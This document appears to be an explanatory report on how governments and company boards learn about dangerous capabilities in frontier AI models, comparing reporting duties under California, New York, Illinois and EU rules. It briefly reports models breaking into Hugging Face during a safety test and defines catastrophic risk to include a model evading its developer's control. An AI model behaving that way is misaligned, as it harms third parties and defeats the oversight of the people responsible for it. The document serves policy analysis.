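# Mandatory reporting and board oversight of frontier AI development

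## Background: frontier developers, regulators and boards

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies usually learn of a dangerous new ability in a model before anyone else does, because their staff train, test and work with the model before the public can use it. Two mechanisms can inform people other than the company's executives. One is mandatory reporting, a legal duty to tell a government body certain facts about a model or an incident. The other is oversight by the company's board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can fire them.

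In August 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. The company told Axios, which reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's response to that finding and to a separate security incident. OpenAI had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company said tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

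A company that stops development while its rivals continue can lose customers, staff and investors, which gives its managers a reason to carry on. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he thinks companies can also lead each other to do better by example. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that each layer of management has an incentive to pass good news upward, so senior executives may hear only a small part of what they need to know about a risk.

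Managers do sometimes delay a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as the company's head of safety systems told reporters. But the people who made that decision would also bear its commercial cost. If they had released the model, outsiders would probably have had to wait for a legal filing or a leak to learn of the concerns.

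### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

Legislators need a more precise threshold than "near the highest level", and so far they have mostly used computing power. California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the EU's safety duties start at 10^25 (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). This measure is rough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A company at the frontier can therefore have leading models that fall below California's threshold.

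A dangerous capability change is an increase in what a model can do, or a shift in how it behaves, that makes serious harm materially more likely. For example, a model that could solve only textbook hacking exercises in March might, after more training, be able to break into a well-defended company network without human help by May.

Developers try to decide beforehand which changes matter by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards or halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

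A developer sets thresholds in its safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they had much the same components: thresholds, protection against theft of the model, measures against misuse, and conditions for calling off a release.

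The underlying logic is if-then. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of very large economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, it must pause development. In practice the developer picks the numbers, whereas in aviation, Campos and colleagues note, a government agency sets the limit at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

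### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer plans to train a model called Heron. It first decides how much computing power to use and estimates, from the results of smaller models, which thresholds Heron might cross. Training then runs for weeks or months. Two thirds of the way through, Heron's scores on hacking tasks jump. The researchers in charge of the run see the jump, and perhaps a safety team that follows the same charts does too. Senior managers know only if someone tells them, and nobody outside the company knows. Heron already poses some danger at this point. METR observed in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a thief can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as soon as they exist, and that stopping the training does not remove that risk.

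Internal testing follows, though in practice it overlaps with training. The safety team runs the tests in the company's framework on Heron and takes the results to the executives. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A director may therefore hear about Heron at this point, if managers are frank in their papers to the board. Outside evaluators may hear too, if the company invites them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch. Outsiders can also find out when a model harms them. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during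 a safety test in July 2026.

Then the company starts to use Heron itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Using Heron to write and check code for the company's own engineers would be internal deployment. This stage can last weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

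Employees often work with versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and they may let a model edit experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer could do. Many more of them could now see Heron do something alarming. Outsiders, however, can see little more than before. A product on sale draws user complaints, research studies, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use draws none of these, and that a regulator cannot reliably work out for itself which systems a company is running. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

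In 2026, a few outside evaluators gained internal access to frontier developers by invitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any of the four could have withdrawn partway through without public notice. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its systems or staff.

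Outside evaluators with access to a developer's evidence may not be free to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the details could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

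Once Heron is released, customers, academics and journalists who are independent of the company can probe it, and any of them might discover the hacking ability that the researchers saw months earlier. Outsiders may also learn of new abilities before the developer does, because a model's abilities can grow without further training when users connect it to new tools or find better ways of instructing it. Some models are released only partly or not at all. Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, so most independent researchers could not examine it.

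### Reporting, testing, auditing and licensing

A regulator is a public body that supervises an activity under a law, usually with powers to make rules, demand information and seek penalties. In New York, the regulator is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the state's new AI law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

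When the developer reports on Heron, it gives the regulator its own account of what it knows. The regulator learns about the hacking ability only if the company has noticed it and describes it candidly. Testing produces new evidence. The developer, a contractor or a government institute sets Heron a series of tasks and measures how well it does, and may find something that the company had missed. An audit examines the company more than the model. An independent examiner goes through records and questions staff to establish whether the company ran the tests and installed the safeguards it promised in its framework.

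Under a licensing requirement, a developer needs the regulator's permission before it takes a given step, such as putting Heron on sale, so it can't sell Heron if the regulator never answers its application. Under a reporting requirement, the developer can go ahead with the sale even if the regulator never responds to its report, unless some other rule prevents it.

Governments can combine these tools. *Certified Safe* (2024) discusses a framework proposed by US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would have made a licence conditional on testing before release and a programme for reporting incidents, with audits of applicants. Officials can also get close to licensing without a licensing law. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model,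 with access approved customer by customer.

Requiring a document can also hold up training, even if nobody has to approve it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Under a rule like that, training would stop if the document were missing, but a weak document might be enough for it to continue.

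Regulators in older industries can oversee companies more closely than an AI regulator that only receives reports. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where US government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must submit their trial plans before testing starts.

### The board of directors

A board of directors holds the highest authority inside a company. Shareholders normally elect its members. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day with other senior managers. This group, including the chief executive, is called management. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. The chief executive often sits on the board as well, but the two bodies still have different roles. Management makes decisions such as whether to release Heron, and the board judges whether management is fit to make them.

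Frontier developers have changed the usual way of choosing directors. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the nonprofit that controls it kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect part of its board.

Boards delegate detailed work to committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject and report to the full board. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must have an audit committee, and banks often have a risk committee too. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee. Campos and colleagues consider the board important because no other body inside the company oversees senior management's decisions, and because it is specifically tasked with taking a longer view.

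A board learns about the company mostly from papers that management writes. An internal audit unit, which checks the company's risk controls and reports to the board instead of to management, can give directors their own source of information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for such units at a time when there was "hardly any assurance of developers' internal governance".

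Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose founding documents name a benefit to society that they will pursue alongside profit. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors therefore have legal room to delay Heron at the shareholders' expense, but the public has no right to make them do so, since only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. Directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up some system for hearing about serious risks.

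A regulator may therefore read detailed reports about Heron but have no power to stop it, while a board that does have that power may never see the test results. This raises the questions of what a developer must report, to whom and when, and whether reporting changes what happens next.

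## Why governments would compel developers to report

The case for mandatory reporting rests on five premises:

1. A model can pose a serious risk before its developer releases it.
2. The developer sees the evidence of that risk before anyone else does.
3. Developers will not reliably share the evidence unless the law makes them.
4. A government that has the evidence can reduce the risk.
5. The reduction in risk is worth more than the reporting costs.

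If all five premises hold, a government has good reason to require reporting by law. The premise about what governments can do is the least certain, because it depends on how competent officials are as well as how companies behave.

### Risk before release

Some dangers arise only after release, since a criminal can't get help with malware from a model that only employees can use. But theft and accidents during testing can happen before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

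*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives another reason why it may be too late if governments first learn of a model at its release. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run the finished model. Training also creates many copies of the weights, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. If a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model and then deleted it, other countries would have no known way to verify that every copy was gone.

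Nobody knows in advance where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early. At a minimum, developers would have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and the law would protect employees who speak out. Without these rules, a company could train and release a model that crosses that point before officials knew the model existed.

This argument only partly supports reporting. Barnett mainly wants governments to be able to monitor chips and data centres, and accepts that this may be of little use to a government that relies on companies' reports. Officials could learn from reports when to act, but they would still need a way to do so. The premise does not depend on AI becoming catastrophic, since someone who stole a model that is merely very good at hacking could do serious damage.

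### Who has the evidence

Developers have the first chance to notice most dangerous changes, but only if they look for them, and a reporting law can't make a company disclose what it never found. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed AI companies about their safety practices. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed two technical safety teams with four full-time staff between them. It also said it had not tried training its latest flagship model to excel at dangerous tasks, which is one way to find out what a determined misuser could get from it.

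Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and that disclosure may expose them to lawsuits. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise engineers to write less down. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which protect a company from liability arising from what it reports.

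That would help a company that has already found something, but it would do less for one that would prefer not to find out. Legislators would probably also have to require certain tests, or make developers state which ones they skipped. The objection is a good reason to pair reporting with testing, but a weaker reason to have no reporting, because companies also need test results to run their own safety frameworks.

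### Would developers share it anyway?

Developers already share a good deal about their models. OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra before release, and four companies let METR examine their internal models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the US standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

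Companies have several reasons not to report voluntarily. Kolt and colleagues mention the loss of commercial secrets, damage to reputation, and legal exposure. Developers also face a coordination problem, because a developer may be willing to report its failures if its competitors do the same, but not if it would be the only one in the news.

In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether a formal written policy required them to notify outside authorities when testing showed that a model exceeded their own threshold for unacceptable risk, even if they would not release the model. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said its policy required prompt disclosure to a regulator. Zhipu also reported a 24-hour channel to government agencies for emergencies in particular areas of risk. xAI did not select the option for such a channel, and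 OpenAI's longer answer described its ability to withdraw a model quickly and the coordination among its own teams but did not mention a government.

The three companies' answers suggest that in 2025, whether a government heard about an unacceptable risk at OpenAI or xAI depended on the judgement of whoever was in charge at the time. This is weak evidence, because the companies were describing themselves, and a company may ignore its policy or report a risk without having one.

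Voluntary reporting schemes could be made firmer. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. But companies could still decline to join, which is the main reason that reliable reporting requires a legal duty. Such a duty also binds competitors equally, which removes much of the fear of disclosing first. However, a company under compulsion may disclose only what the law demands, whereas METR's invited evaluators got access to the models themselves. A sensible government would therefore want both mandatory reporting and voluntary cooperation.

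### The first US attempt

The United States first tried to compel reporting through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

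The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to selected companies on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed replacing the survey, which the Institute for Law & AI called a one-off, with regular reporting. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the proposed rule as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence. Officials wanted to know which models the armed forces' suppliers could rely on and which an adversary might misuse.

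The bureau set out the details in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have applied to any US company or individual that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster would also have had to report. The process had three steps:

- Every quarter, the company would email the bureau a notice of its current and planned activities.
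- The bureau would reply with questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. They would cover the training itself, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The bureau could also ask about other matters of safety or national security.
- If the answers were unclear, the bureau could ask for clarification within seven days.

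This timetable was slow for a risk that can appear in a week. Suppose Heron's developer sends its notice on 15 April and answers the bureau's questions in mid-May, and Heron's hacking scores jump a few days later. The next notice is due on 15 July, and the company then has 30 days to answer questions, so the bureau might not learn of the jump until mid-August. The rule tied reports to computing power and the calendar, so a discovery about Heron's abilities would not have brought one forward.

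President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule never took effect, though some web pages still describe it as pending. It would have added section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but Counsel Stack's June 2026 copy of those regulations, *Industrial Base Surveys*, ends at section 702.6. The rule is also missing from the Commerce Department's entries in the federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists the regulatory and deregulatory actions agencies completed in fiscal year 2025.

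Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order did not address a national "reporting and disclosure standard", which the administration had raised about six months earlier. The firm also wondered whether officials might use the voluntary review to extract concessions. If so, companies could be pressured to disclose information without the fixed duties and deadlines of a published rule. Some members of Congress have proposed compulsory testing instead.

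### What a government could do with a report

Kolt and colleagues propose that government receive everything developers report, including plans for upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would see test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards, but not the commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own.

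Each recipient could then respond differently. If a company reported that its model had new biological abilities, national security specialists in government could propose further tests or stronger safeguards. A rival could check its own models for the same abilities and revise its safety framework. In Heron's case, even a cybersecurity agency with no power to stop the release could warn hospitals and power companies to fix vulnerable software before the model, or one like it, became widely available.

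All of this requires officials who understand the reports, and agencies may not have them. Kolt and colleagues say that recipients need technical competence, legal authority, independence and the ability to keep secrets, and that governments will need considerable time and talent to develop these. The Congressional Research Service observes that the June 2026 order relied on existing budgets, which left it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work.

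The small number of companies makes reviewing the reports more manageable. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. A modest team of specialists could plausibly read everything they file, if the government could recruit those specialists in competition with the same companies. If a legislature requires reports but doesn't fund the team, the reports might still help investigators after a disaster, but they would do little to prevent one.

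Reporting could also become a formality, as lawyers learn what satisfies the agency and each report comes to resemble the last. The second step of the 2024 rule partly addressed this by letting officials choose their questions after seeing the notice and press for clarification. Kolt and colleagues would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it. The choice of trigger probably matters too, because a company can fill in a quarterly form from a template more easily than it can a report about a sudden jump in a model's hacking scores.

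### What reporting costs

Reporting itself seems to require little staff time. The bureau estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all affected companies. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. An agency has some incentive to keep such estimates low, but even ten times as many hours would require fewer than two full-time employees per company.

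The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the concerns of opponents of regulation, who fear that new rules could burden small firms, discourage experiments and weaken the United States in its competition with China. Reporting rules with a high threshold mostly spare small firms, and filing a report need not slow research. Security is a stronger objection, because an agency that holds sensitive details of every frontier model is an attractive target for spies, and a leak could spread the capabilities that the agency was trying to contain.

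Early rules could also lock in the wrong practices. For example, when the bureau proposed its 2024 rule, the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded virtually every model in use and was meant to catch the next generation. Two years later, it would have missed some models at the frontier, as Kaplan's disclosure about Claude shows. The bureau planned to update its threshold, but an agency can easily fall behind, and companies that have built their compliance departments around an old rule may resist a new one.

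Governments face what *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act too soon, they may entrench ineffective policies, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends the approach of California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies can then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

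This is a good reply where reporting is concerned. A law that requires evidence about safety tests commits a government to much less than a law that prescribes the tests, and if a common practice turns out to be useless, the reports may help reveal that. But the reply depends on the verification. Without it, officials would be collecting companies' own accounts of practices the companies chose, and could easily mistake a widespread practice for an effective one. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to become better able to evaluate models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

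## What the laws in force make developers report

Two laws now require frontier developers to disclose what they know about their models. The duties in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, began on 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for the most capable models since August 2026.

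New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law and reduced its penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Illinois followed in July. Its law goes further than New York's and California's by requiring a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

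The three state laws share most of their wording. They add little to what the leading companies were already doing, and mostly make compulsory the documents that companies used to publish by choice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, found that the most demanding proposals failed while bills that matched industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer state bills requires this.

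### Who is covered

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that passes its threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois use the same definition.

All three states place extra duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from internal use.

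The penalty clauses for these duties also cover only large frontier developers. A start-up that raised $3 billion and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it had any customers would have to report a critical safety incident to California, but would not face SB 53's civil penalty if it failed to do so. Few companies are likely to be in this position, since most that can afford to train such a model have large revenues or a parent company with large revenues. But a new, well-funded laboratory might be, and it could also have less experience managing dangerous models.

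The EU sets its main threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. According to CSIS, providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can designate a smaller model as posing the same level of risk. Kodama and Chen note that it can also give a company a waiver.

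The Act describes these duties in broad terms. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and must show that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. The company may also receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how it operates.

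The laws also differ in which dangers they cover. In the three states, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

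This definition would cover an attack on a power grid that the hypothetical model Heron carried out on its own, but probably not the same attack if a criminal gang directed Heron step by step, because people would be overseeing it. The EU's Code covers offensive hacking in general, along with harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

The table lists the main duties. The state entries cover large frontier developers, and the EU entries cover companies that have signed the Code.

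| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Model threshold** | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation |
| **Public documents** | Safety framework; transparency report | Safety framework; transparency report | Safety framework; transparency report; redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
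| **Documents for the regulator** | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and the redacted audit report | Full framework; full model report; incident reports |
| **Deadline for the framework** | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | As California | As California | Confirmed at least two weeks before sale |
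| **Deadline for the report on a model** | By release | By release | By release | By release, then at least every six months for the most capable models |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The published safety framework

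A large frontier developer in California must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and its handling of risks from internal use. The company must also explain how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using one extensively itself.

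SB 53 specifies which subjects developers must report on but not what standards they must meet. A company could set its threshold for hacking so high that no model would reach it for years, and it would probably still meet this part of the law if it described the threshold and followed its own rules. It could also state that it consults outside evaluators only when it sees fit.

New York requires somewhat more detail than California. Developers in California must describe how they "approach" each subject, while those in New York must describe "in detail" how they handle it, according to New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). The difference could matter if regulators enforce it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing its law.

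Companies can change their frameworks without permission. They must review each framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and a justification. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe the type of material they removed and why. They must keep the complete version for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to the state, so California's regulator, the Office of Emergency Services, normally sees only the published version.

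New York's regulator has more discretion to change this. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send the office their frameworks.

The EU's Code sets stricter requirements for what a company's framework must contain. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require, and go ahead with development, sale or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still picks the tiers, but it must justify them to the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation.

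The Code also requires a company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If Heron's developer expected its next model to reach a new tier of hacking ability within nine months, the AI Office would know roughly how long it had to prepare. SB 53's ten subjects include no similar forecast. Forecasts of AI capabilities are often wrong, but officials would learn more from even a wide range of dates than from a list of thresholds.

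### The transparency report at release

The state laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic version contains little about safety. It gives the company's website and a way to contact the company, along with the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

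A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish alongside a new model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that researchers can compare and check them more easily.

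The company might report that it tested Heron's hacking skills, that Heron reached the High threshold, that one outside firm repeated some of the tests, and that new filters block most harmful requests. This could help a bank decide whether to strengthen its defences. But an outside expert could not use the report to judge whether the tests were any good, because the law requires only a summary.

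The report's timing also limits its use as a warning. The company can publish it when it releases the model, so neither officials nor the public are guaranteed any time to respond. Under the law, a model is released only when the company makes it available to third parties for use, so months of work with Heron inside the company would not trigger a report.

Developers often improve a model after release, and a series of small improvements can add up to a dangerous change in capability. SB 53 requires a new report only if a modification is substantial, and each developer describes in its own framework how it decides that. A company that wanted to publish fewer reports could therefore set a high threshold, though it would have to do so publicly.

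### The EU model report

A company that follows the EU's Code gives the AI Office a much longer document, the Safety and Security Model Report. It can't redact the report unless national security law requires it to. The public may see only a summary.

In the core of the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including how much margin for error it has allowed and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Heron's developer might argue that the model's hacking ability is acceptable because its filters stop nearly all harmful requests. It might add that this argument would fail if someone found a reliable way around the filters, so officials would know what to watch for.

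The company must also supply the evidence:

- **Test results.** It provides all results relevant to the model's serious risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests. It compares the risks with safeguards in place against the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities.
- **Samples.** It includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.
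- **Outside reports.** It attaches any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.
- **Plans.** It describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ in their abilities and behaviour.

The samples are a simple but valuable check. A company could report that Heron failed 90% of a set of hacking tasks when the only cause was a broken tool that kept crashing. An official who read five random attempts would have a good chance of noticing the crashes. Five would be too few to reveal a behaviour that appears in, say, one attempt in a hundred, which is presumably why the AI Office can ask for more.

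The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on sale. The Code lets a company deliver it up to 15 business days late if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim version. The interim version must justify proceeding but need not include the test results. Customers could therefore be using Heron for three weeks before officials see the evidence that it is safe.

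The company must then update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a near miss, further training, or access to new tools that makes the model more capable. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the company must finish the new assessment before making the change available. It must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is about as safe as a model the company has already assessed.

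This is far closer to what a regulator would need to spot a dangerous capability change than anything in the state laws. It also depends much more on the regulator having staff to read it. When the Commission published the Code, the independent experts who had led drafting of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that tracking developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" there.

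### A model between the thresholds

Suppose Heron took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is six times the EU's threshold but 60% of the states' threshold. If Heron's developer sells it in Europe and has signed the Code, it must give the AI Office a full model report. In California, Heron doesn't count as a frontier model, so the developer doesn't have to publish even the basic transparency report.

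It makes little difference whether the developer has also trained a larger model. Suppose it has trained one with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year. The company is now a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires the framework to apply to its frontier models, and the duties to publish transparency reports, report incidents and summarise internal risks are also tied to frontier models. These duties would therefore cover the larger model but not Heron, even if Heron were better at hacking.

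A few of SB 53's duties reach further. The protections for employees who report dangers cover a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size. The ban on false statements also covers statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

If the developer has never started training a model above 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier developer, and none of these duties apply. But another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring Heron's total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

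Companies can also produce strong small models through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The state laws count the computing power used to modify a model later, but they don't mention the computing power used to train a separate model it learned from. CSIS reports that an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but New York's legislators later removed that provision. A distilled model would therefore probably fall outside the state laws unless its own training exceeded the threshold.

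Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fall below the states' threshold. Since he wrote "most", at least one presumably exceeds it, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer. But SB 53 would not require transparency reports for the others. A company may publish them anyway, and its rivals and customers may expect it to, but the public would then be relying again on the voluntary disclosure that the law was supposed to replace.

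CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models. In May 2026, Epoch listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The states' duties would apply to the three models above 10^26, while the EU's stricter duties would apply to all eighteen or so if their developers offered them in Europe.

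These figures are uncertain. Epoch can't count models that companies keep to themselves, although a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude models have typically been too high. So outsiders can't reliably tell which models the state laws cover, and a regulator may have to rely on what the developer reports.

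One major advantage of using computing power as a threshold is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training, so it can tell in advance which rules will apply. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but a company might not know it had crossed the threshold until after testing the model.

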